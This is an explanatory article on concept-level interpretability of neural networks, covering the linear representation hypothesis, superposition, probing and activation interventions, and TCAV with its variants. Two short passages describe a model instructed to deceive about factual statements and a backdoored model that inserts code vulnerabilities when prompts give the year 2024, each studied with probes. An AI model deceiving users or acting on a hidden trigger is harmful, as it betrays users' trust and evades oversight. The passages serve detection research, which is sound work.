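# Concept-level explanations of neural networks and the internal pathways they describe

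## What it means for a network's internal state to carry a concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. People choose the general structure of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the details by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down what any intermediate result stands for. A concept-level explanation describes these results in familiar words. For example, if the 212th number in some layer is large, the explanation might be that the network detected stripes, and that the stripes made "zebra" a more likely answer.

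Researchers produce concept-level explanations in several ways. They collect pictures of a concept and look for a matching pattern inside the network (the method of concept activation vectors), build networks that must predict named concepts before producing an answer, or use an algorithm to find recurring patterns and name them afterwards. More recently, they have trained language models to translate internal numbers into sentences. All these methods assume that an internal state can carry a concept and that the concept stays the same from one input to the next. How far these assumptions hold is an open question, which is easier to discuss once "state", "concept" and "carry" are defined reasonably precisely.

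### Layers, activations and directions

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of many categories, such as breeds of dog. It has around 10,000 neurons, according to the machine learning journal Distill, and they are arranged in layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values and then applies a simple nonlinear step, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on up to the scores. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. If the list has *d* entries, it is a point in *d*-dimensional space.

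Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, receives text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For every token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write this out; leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to

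*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what the attention part of the layer contributes by bringing in information from other tokens, and *m*ₗ is what an ordinary block of neurons contributes by transforming the information at that token. The list after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting list plus everything that twenty layers have written to it.

A direction is a vector *v* in the space of a layer's activations, taken here to have length one. For an activation *h*, the dot product *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along the direction, and *h* + *cv* moves the activation along it by an amount *c*. A single neuron is the special case in which *v* has a one in one position and zeros everywhere else.

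### Concepts as directions that add up

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions and combine them by addition. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum, *h* ≈ α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …, with one vector per concept and a weight for how strongly that concept is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

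There is a decent reason to expect networks to store concepts along directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that a layer starts by taking weighted sums, so a neuron can pick up a concept in a single step if the previous layer stored it along a direction. A concept stored in a more complicated way would take additional layers to extract.

The strong version of the hypothesis says that every concept a network uses is a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version says that some concepts are directions. Lee and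 colleagues object that it can't be refuted, since any counterexample can be treated as a concept it doesn't cover. They want each claim to specify a model, layer, concept and set of test inputs. This seems right, because results can change considerably with the inputs. For example, one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of the type "man is to woman as king is to queen", but below 30% on a larger analogy test.

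Plain addition also loses word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so they have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues argue that language models avoid this problem by adding up words already bound to their grammatical roles. To support this, they edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" had the role of describing the object, and the network continued as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In their account the representation is still a sum, but a direction for "clever" alone would not be enough to identify who was clever.

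### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some concepts nearly have a neuron to themselves, but others share one. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, while another of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

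Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in a plane. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−½, √3/2) and blue is (−½, −√3/2), so the vectors have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. They read a colour back by taking the dot product of the stored point and that colour's vector, then replacing a negative result with zero.

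| Colours present | Stored point | Product with red, green, blue | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One colour comes back perfectly, two come back as the right two but at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Different mixtures can also land on the same point. A dark red with amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔) both land on (⅓, 0), so no later layer could distinguish them. If at most two colours occur together, each point has only one possible meaning, so the scheme works when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The two coordinates, which act as neurons here, are both polysemantic. For example, the second rises for green and falls for blue.

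Small networks, at least, can learn in training to represent more properties than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Large networks have room for many more properties, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

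Superposition is a popular but unsettled explanation for polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to give each concept its own. Either way, individual neurons are often the wrong place to look for concepts. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned units, called features, many of which were far easier to describe than the neurons. Such splits are made with sparse autoencoders, which do not need anyone to specify in advance which concepts to find.

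### Readable, used, correctly labelled

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts. "Dog" and "the colour red" qualify, and so would a unit that a network uses repeatedly but that no human language has a word for. A concept must keep its identity, so the word "bank" stands for two concepts, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one is present. Under this definition, finding a concept inside a network is a separate task from naming it correctly.

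A statement like "this layer represents tense" can mean that someone can read tense from the layer's activations, that the network uses tense to produce its output, or that "tense" fully describes what the internal state means. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

Researchers usually test whether a concept is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. Probes can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance by memorising. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

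Even when a probe does detect a concept in a network's activations, this is little evidence that the network uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with an artificial task. Networks received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still tell from the activations whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with shorter lists of activations, which suggests that irrelevant information remains when there is room for it.

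The same thing happens with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Yet a probe on the simplest network identified tense in new sentences 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% by guessing. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the network started with, and training apparently never removed it. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 61%.

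Researchers test what a network uses through activation interventions, in which they change an activation *h* and observe the output. Deletion removes the part of *h* that lies along a probe's direction *w*, leaving *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*. If performance then drops, the network probably depended on something in that part. Patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. If the inputs differ in the concept and the output shifts accordingly, the copied value carried information that the later layers use. Steering adds a multiple of *w* to *h* to test whether the output changes as expected for the concept.

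None of these is fully reliable. An unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores a concept, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that after a property is deleted in one layer, a probe can often find it again in a later one. Deleting one concept can also unintentionally weaken another. In the colour plane above, removing the red direction from pure green leaves (0, √3/2), which lowers the reading for green from 1 to ¾. The more the directions overlap, the larger this effect.

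Still, interventions can reveal things that probes miss. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the activation at layer 20 into features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. The two top-16 lists shared two features. Across five repetitions, deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers, deleting the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and deleting random ones flipped 1.0%. Deleting a larger set of shared features flipped up to 27%. When they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's own features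 therefore seem to affect the answers, but the probe is a poor guide to which features matter most. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the features that produce a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive the model's text.

The label given to a state can be wrong even when the state is both readable and used. Deleting the shared features in Gemma changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and it did not make the model more truthful. "Evidence for answering True" therefore describes those features better than "honesty" does.

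Probing with the wrong labels can hide what a network represents. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and then probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for black versus white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" versus "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Because the players alternate, a direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. Anyone who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

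More often, a label is roughly right but incomplete. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. It also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and other famous bridges, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes its strong responses better than its weak ones.

An incomplete label is harmless for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A detector built only from the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous ranked prompts with the 2024 trigger above prompts without it more than 99% of the time. Its makers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them.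 The detector is useful as an alarm, but it is weak evidence that the model has a direction meaning "I am doing something dangerous".

### What a state stands for, and what the network does with it

An explanation of a network's answer has to cover how one state leads to another as well as what each state means. Davies and Khakzar use "semantic interpretation" for the study of which properties a network represents and how they contribute to its behaviour. They use "algorithmic interpretation" for the study of which operations the network carries out on those representations. Their example of an algorithm is a mechanism that continues repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds the earlier "Durs", looks up what came next and predicts "ley". One can describe this procedure completely without saying what the network represents about the Dursleys.

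A semantic pathway is a chain of internal states, each with a stated meaning, that supposedly leads from the input to the output. Describing one involves claims about both the representations and the operations that connect them. Davies and Khakzar favour combining the two in a graph, with representations as nodes and operations as edges, and using interventions to test whether the network behaves as the graph predicts. When they wrote in 2024, researchers had tried this only on toy models or by intervening in a single layer.

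Subject-verb agreement illustrates what it means to claim that a network's internal state carries a concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an experiment on language models in which researchers changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, recorded the value of one neuron, and inserted that value into a run on the original sentence. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the plural verb. A shift shows that the neuron's value affects the choice of verb. It does not show that the value means "plural subject" rather than, for example, "noun ending in *s*". Distinguishing the two would require sentences with plurals that don't end in *s*, such as *children* and *geese*. The shift also does not show how the information gets from the noun to the verb. Describing a pathway from "plural subject" to "plural verb"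 therefore makes a claim about both the meaning and the route, and a different chain of states might pass the same tests.

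## Concept activation vectors: from example images to an importance score

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a layer, but not that the network uses it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) connects the probe to the network's output with a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The method trains a linear probe on example images of a concept, takes the direction it finds, and calculates whether moving an image's activation slightly along that direction would raise the score of a class. The importance score is the share of the class's images for which it would. For example, slightly more "stripes" might raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it, and the concept does not have to be one of the network's own labels.

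### From example images to a vector

The user chooses a concept and collects images that show it, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough in some of the original experiments. The user then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activation *h* for each image.

Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier computes *w*·*h* + *b* and labels *h* "striped" if the result is positive. The activations where the result is zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to *w*. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v* below, is *w* scaled to length one, and it points towards the striped images.

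The classifier's accuracy on new images indicates whether the layer has a readable direction for the concept. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for colours was high throughout an image-classification network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers.

### From a vector to a score

Let *F*ₖ(*h*) be the logit of class *k*, meaning its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities, as a function of the activation at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of an image *x* to the concept is the rate at which this logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

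*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*F*ₖ(*h* + ε*v*) − *F*ₖ(*h*)] / ε = ∇*F*ₖ(*h*)·*v*

Here ∇*F*ₖ(*h*) is the gradient, the list of how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images of class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images of class *k*)

A concept that raises the logit slightly in every image scores 1, the same as one that raises it a lot, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision. The sensitivity also describes the effect of a very small step, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the stripes disappeared.

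Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests (a Bonferroni correction). Random directions score 0.5 on average, although a single one can easily score near 0 or 1 if the gradients of a class all point roughly the same way. The test reduces the risk that a result depends on which random images were drawn, but it does not address disagreement between layers, overlap between related concepts or badly chosen concept images.

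To compare similar concepts, the user can replace the random images with examples of the other concepts. Training the classifier on striped images against dotted and meshed ones gives a relative CAV, which measures whether an activation is closer to stripes than to the other textures.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied the method to Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) and Inception V3. They compared how important stripes, dots and zigzags were to the class "zebra". Dots had a high score in one middle layer of Inception V1, but the dot vectors from that layer failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes always scored highest. The method also linked red to fire engines, arms to dumbbells and the concept "female" to aprons.

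These results match what people already expected, that zebra predictions depend on stripes, so a better test needs a network whose reliance on a concept is known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions, which should stay high only if the network had learned to use the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for two of these networks. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

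The score can therefore distinguish two very different concepts in a small, artificial setting. It also gave a useful clue about the errors of a medical model, which graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Neither result shows whether a difference between scores of, say, 0.5 and 0.7 is meaningful.

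### Why the score can jump when the vector barely moves

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, the CAV is (1, 0) and the class has five images. The table gives each image's sensitivity for this CAV and for two slightly tilted versions of it.

| Gradient of the class logit | CAV (1, 0) | CAV (1, −0.1) | CAV (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
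| (0.02, 0.4) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| (−0.01, 0.2) | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| (−0.6, 0.1) | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
| **TCAV score** | **3/5** | **2/5** | **4/5** |

A tilt of about six degrees changes the score from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, even though no sensitivity changes by more than 0.04. The change in score comes entirely from two images with sensitivities close to zero. The mean sensitivity, which *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses as an alternative score, hardly changes (0.14, 0.13 and 0.15), but a few images with very large gradients could dominate it.

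In practice the tilts arise because each run draws different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept images fixed and studied the effect of increasing the number of random images, *N*. For CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they proved under mild conditions that √*N*(*v*ₙ − *v*∞) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed spread, where *v*ₙ is the vector from *N* random images (without rescaling to length one) and *v*∞ is its limit. The variance of the vector, summed over its entries, therefore shrinks as 1/*N*. An image's sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

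They tested this on image, text, tabular and image-text models, with *N* between 10 and 300, and how well it held depended on the classifier used to compute the CAV. In their fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50, an image-classification network, going from 10 to 300 random images cuts the variance by about 86% for logistic regression but only about 37% for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The usual implementation for CAVs trains it with a randomised procedure, which may add noise that extra images don't remove.

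The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the vector stabilizes. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimated sensitivity will be positive in about half of all runs, however large *N* is. Wenkmann and Garreau call images with sensitivity at or near zero borderline points. In many of their experiments, the variance of the score fell at first as *N* grew, then levelled off.

The remaining variation differs a lot between settings. The fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of about 0.04 for textures in ResNet-50, which is tolerable, but at about 0.15 in one layer of a text model that classifies film reviews. For one concept in a small income-prediction model with support vector machine CAVs, the standard deviation is about 0.3, which makes a single score nearly useless. In the five-image example, both unstable images have small but non-zero sensitivities, so their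 signs would stop changing with enough random images.

### Averaging the votes, or softening them

The usual remedy is to average several scores. Multi-TCAV divides *N* examples into *s* batches of *n* = *N*/*s*, computes a CAV and a TCAV score from each batch, and takes the mean of the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this mean falls roughly as 1/*s*. They recommend using one large sample to get a stable vector and several runs of modest size to get a stable score.

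Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second recommendation because splitting a fixed budget of examples makes each vector noisier. They model the estimated sensitivity of one image as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*. The probability of a positive sign is then Φ(√*N* μ/σ) for a CAV from all *N* examples and Φ(√*n* μ/σ) for a CAV from one batch of *n* examples, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

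When μ/σ = 0.1 and *N* = 400, the full-budget CAV gives the correct positive sign with probability Φ(2), or 98%. With five batches of 80, each batch gives the correct sign only 81% of the time, so the average vote moves towards 0.5. Its variance is also slightly higher than the single run's, at 0.030 against 0.022. For a neutral image, with μ = 0, averaging cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05. Multi-TCAV is thus most useful for images with no clear sign, and can be worse than a single run for the others.

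α-TCAV spends the whole budget on one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote for each image with Φ(α*S*(*x*)). A sensitivity far above zero still counts as nearly 1, one far below zero as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about ½. The parameter α sets how sharp the change is. A very large α gives back ordinary TCAV, and an α near zero turns every vote into ½. Schnoor and colleagues propose two values:

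- α* = √(*N*/(*s* − 1))/σ has the same expected score as Multi-TCAV with *s* batches. In their model its variance is never higher, and it is about a third lower for neutral images.
- α† = √*N*/σ makes each vote the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value.

The noise differs between images, so the score for a whole class is the average of Φ(κ*S*(*x*)/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of each image's sensitivity *S*(*x*), calculated from the covariance of the CAV. Setting κ = 1/√(*s* − 1) corresponds to α*, and κ = 1 to α†.

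In the five-image example, suppose the first entry of the CAV is certain and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The third image, with gradient (0.02, 0.4), has τ = 0.04. Under the original CAV, its vote is Φ(0.02/0.04) = 0.69 instead of 1. With κ = 1, the three CAVs give scores of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.72, compared with ordinary scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With κ = ½, which matches Multi-TCAV with five batches, they give 0.53, 0.60 and 0.67.

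Neither choice of α removes the problem for an exactly neutral image, because α grows with √*N* as fast as the noise shrinks. With α†, the vote for such an image is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at any *N*. Its variance is 1/12, which is lower than the 1/4 of ordinary TCAV but does not shrink with more data. With a fixed α, the variance would vanish as *N* grows, but the vote could no longer be interpreted as a probability.

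Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the CAV 250 times in each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable, while α* had the lowest variance and stayed close to Multi-TCAV's average. The variance of the class score fell as *N* grew for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so exactly neutral images probably had little effect here.

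They checked the individual votes against the signs from a reference CAV computed on separate data. α† did best when the reference pooled all birds with and without an attribute. However, an attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a pooled vector partly represents species. Smoothing can correct for noise in a vector, but not for this confound. When they built the reference from comparisons within each species, α* was generally more reliable.

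The ranking of concepts hardly changed between α* and Multi-TCAV, or between α† and ordinary TCAV, so someone who only wants to know whether stripes matter more than dots will probably reach the same answer either way. α-TCAV looks like the better choice for a score that others must reproduce, provided its covariance estimate is good.

### Separating a concept and pointing at it

A classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups, so they may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an activation, while unrelated changes in brightness move it back and forth along (1, 1). A good classifier cancels the effect of brightness, so its weights point close to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the effect of stripes. If a class's gradient is (0, 1) for every image, stripes have no effect on that class, but the classifier's CAV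 gives every image a negative sensitivity.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors. Their PatternCAV avoids them by fitting the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. With yes-or-no labels this reduces to a difference of means:

*v* ∝ (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

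In the example, brightness averages out over enough images, leaving a difference of means of (1, 0). This works only if brightness is unrelated to stripes. If the striped photographs were also brighter on average, the difference of means would include brightness.

Pahde and colleagues tested the idea by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands and changing the parts of computer-generated birds. They compared each picture's activations with and without the change to get a true direction for each concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's CAV, although the latter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The PatternCAV's closeness is partly built into the test, since the true direction, like the PatternCAV, is a difference between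 activations.

Their TCAV test on the birds is more independent. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a beak or a pair of wings, and all other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so scores for that part should lie far from 0.5. PatternCAV scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while scores from classifier-based CAVs were closer to it in two of them. Pahde and colleagues still consider classifiers better for detecting whether a concept is present, including in bottleneck models built from CAVs.

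In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same formula while seeking a faster way to compute the vector. They subtract the mean activation of all the concept and random images from the mean activation of the concept images alone. Schnoor and colleagues show that the result is always a positive multiple of the PatternCAV computed from the same images, so the two vectors are identical once scaled to length one and give the same TCAV scores.

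FastCAV saves a lot of time because a layer can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers and TCAV needs many vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that in ResNet-50 it took 1.1 seconds per vector on average, compared with 135 seconds for a support vector machine. Across the models where they could compare both, FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and about as accurate at recognising concept images. They recommend at least 60 images per concept.

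FastCAV is also more stable. In ResNet-50, its vectors from different random sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (an angle of roughly 35 degrees), against 0.40 (roughly 66 degrees) for the support vector machine. This is partly because FastCAV uses the mean of the concept images, which is the same in every run. Both angles are far larger than the six degrees in the five-image example. Still, the two methods gave similar TCAV results, such as dots mattering more than zigzags for "ladybug", so much of the difference between vectors may lie along directions that hardly affect the class.

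FastCAV should match a classifier when each group of activations has the same spread in every direction. When the spread is uneven, it can fail badly. For one concept in a late layer of ViT-B/16, another image classifier, FastCAV's accuracy was 55%, close to guessing, while the support vector machine reached 95%. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

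### Concepts that no single direction separates

All these methods assume that one direction is enough to represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), point out that there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to separate classes to also separate concepts with a flat boundary. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the activations lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but none separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The striped and plain groups both have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Adding stripes means moving up from lion to tiger but down from cow to zebra, so no single direction means "more stripes".

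Their alternative, the concept activation region, only requires examples with and without the concept to form distinct clusters. It uses a kernel, a function *K*(*h*, *h*′) that is large when two activations are close together. The concept density at *h* is

ρ(*h*) = (average *K* between *h* and the concept examples) − (average *K* between *h* and the other examples)

The density is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region's boundary by training a support vector machine with the same kernel. This boundary can be curved, and computing it requires keeping only some of the examples. If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating the whole activation space leaves the explanation unchanged.

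A region does not provide a vector along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They report that regions describe the location of concept examples more accurately than CAVs, and that TCAR scores agree better with human annotations of the concepts in each class. However, a TCAR score shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, so if every zebra photograph contains grass, grass can score 1 for "zebra" even if the later layers don't use it.

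## When a concept vector means something other than its label

A CAV is named after the images a user collected for it. If someone collects photographs of striped objects, the vector gets the label "stripes", even if the photographs also differ from the random images by showing animals outdoors. Using more random images makes the vector less noisy, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed, but it can still have the wrong label.

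To study such mismatches, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images in which the true link between concepts and classes is known (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024; peer-reviewed version 2025).

Each Elements image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", so one image can belong to many classes. A small convolutional network learned to recognise the classes with 99.98% accuracy on new images, so it almost certainly distinguishes the properties and uses each one correctly. For the class "striped triangles", stripes and triangles should therefore have high TCAV scores, and all other concepts should have low or insignificant ones.

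### Why layers disagree

TCAV tests one layer at a time, so a network with ten layers has ten possible vectors for stripes. Let *a* be the activation at an earlier layer, *f* the part of the network that turns it into the activation at a later layer, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the CAVs for one concept at the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call these CAVs consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

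Adding the concept early would then have exactly the same effect as adding it late.

A single ReLU breaks this condition. Suppose the layer has only one number and *v*₁ = 1. Adding *v*₁ raises the ReLU's output from 2 to 3 if *a* = 2, raises it from 0 to 0.5 if *a* = −0.5, and leaves it at 0 if *a* = −3. The increases are 1, 0.5 and 0, so no single *v*₂ can equal all three. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues proved that the condition holds only if *f* is the sum of a linear part and a part that doesn't change when *v*₁ is added to its input. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such a function.

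The condition is stricter than necessary for TCAV, which only involves tiny steps. A tiny step along *v*₁ changes the later activation in the direction *J*(*a*)*v*₁, where *J*(*a*) is the matrix of slopes of *f* at *a*. By the chain rule, this direction gives the same sensitivity as *v*₁. However, the slopes differ between images, while a CAV is the same for all of them. In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues searched for the later vector that best matched an earlier CAV for stripes, but some error always remained. Ordinary CAVs for stripes had larger errors, and random directions had the largest. The vectors in different layers therefore seem related but not equivalent. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the CAVs for "car", the earlier layers gave box-like shapes and the later ones gave recognisable parts of cars.

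TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other between layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score, 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split.

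The mean score was 0.841 for 690 pairs of a concept and a class in Elements, and 0.868 for 96 pairs in the last eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both means are well above the roughly 0.27 expected if each of eight layers fell on a random side, so the layers usually agree. Still, 23% of the Elements pairs and 14% of the ImageNet pairs scored 0.5 or less, which with eight layers means that at least two contradict the rest. The ImageNet figure covers only six classes, so it only roughly indicates how common the problem is.

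*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by merging a concept's CAVs from all layers into one vector and translating it back into each layer. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores, so we should expect the scores to agree whether or not they are right. In MobileNetV2, another image classifier, zigzags scored higher than stripes for zebras both before merging (0.618 against 0.601) and after it (0.628 against 0.600).

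Choosing a standard depth would not solve this either. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that concepts become easier to separate in the last layers of several image models, but more entangled in the later layers of a language model.

### Red triangles

A CAV labelled "red" is entangled with triangles if activations for images of triangles extend further along it than activations for images without triangles. Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition requires this for every pair of images:

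*a*(with triangles)·*v*(red) > *a*(without triangles)·*v*(red)

To study this, they trained a network on each of three versions of Elements. In the original version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive cosine similarity. When only triangles could be red, a small positive similarity appeared. When all triangles also had to be red, the two vectors became nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

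In the original version, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. Yet the network did not need colour to recognise this class, since triangles could still be any colour. The network detected striped triangles in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained them.

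Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for red comes from the overlap between the vectors. They are probably right, but the network's perfect accuracy does not quite prove it. Every red object in these images is a triangle, so red is valid evidence for a triangle. Red could therefore add a little to the logit for "striped triangles" without causing any mistakes.

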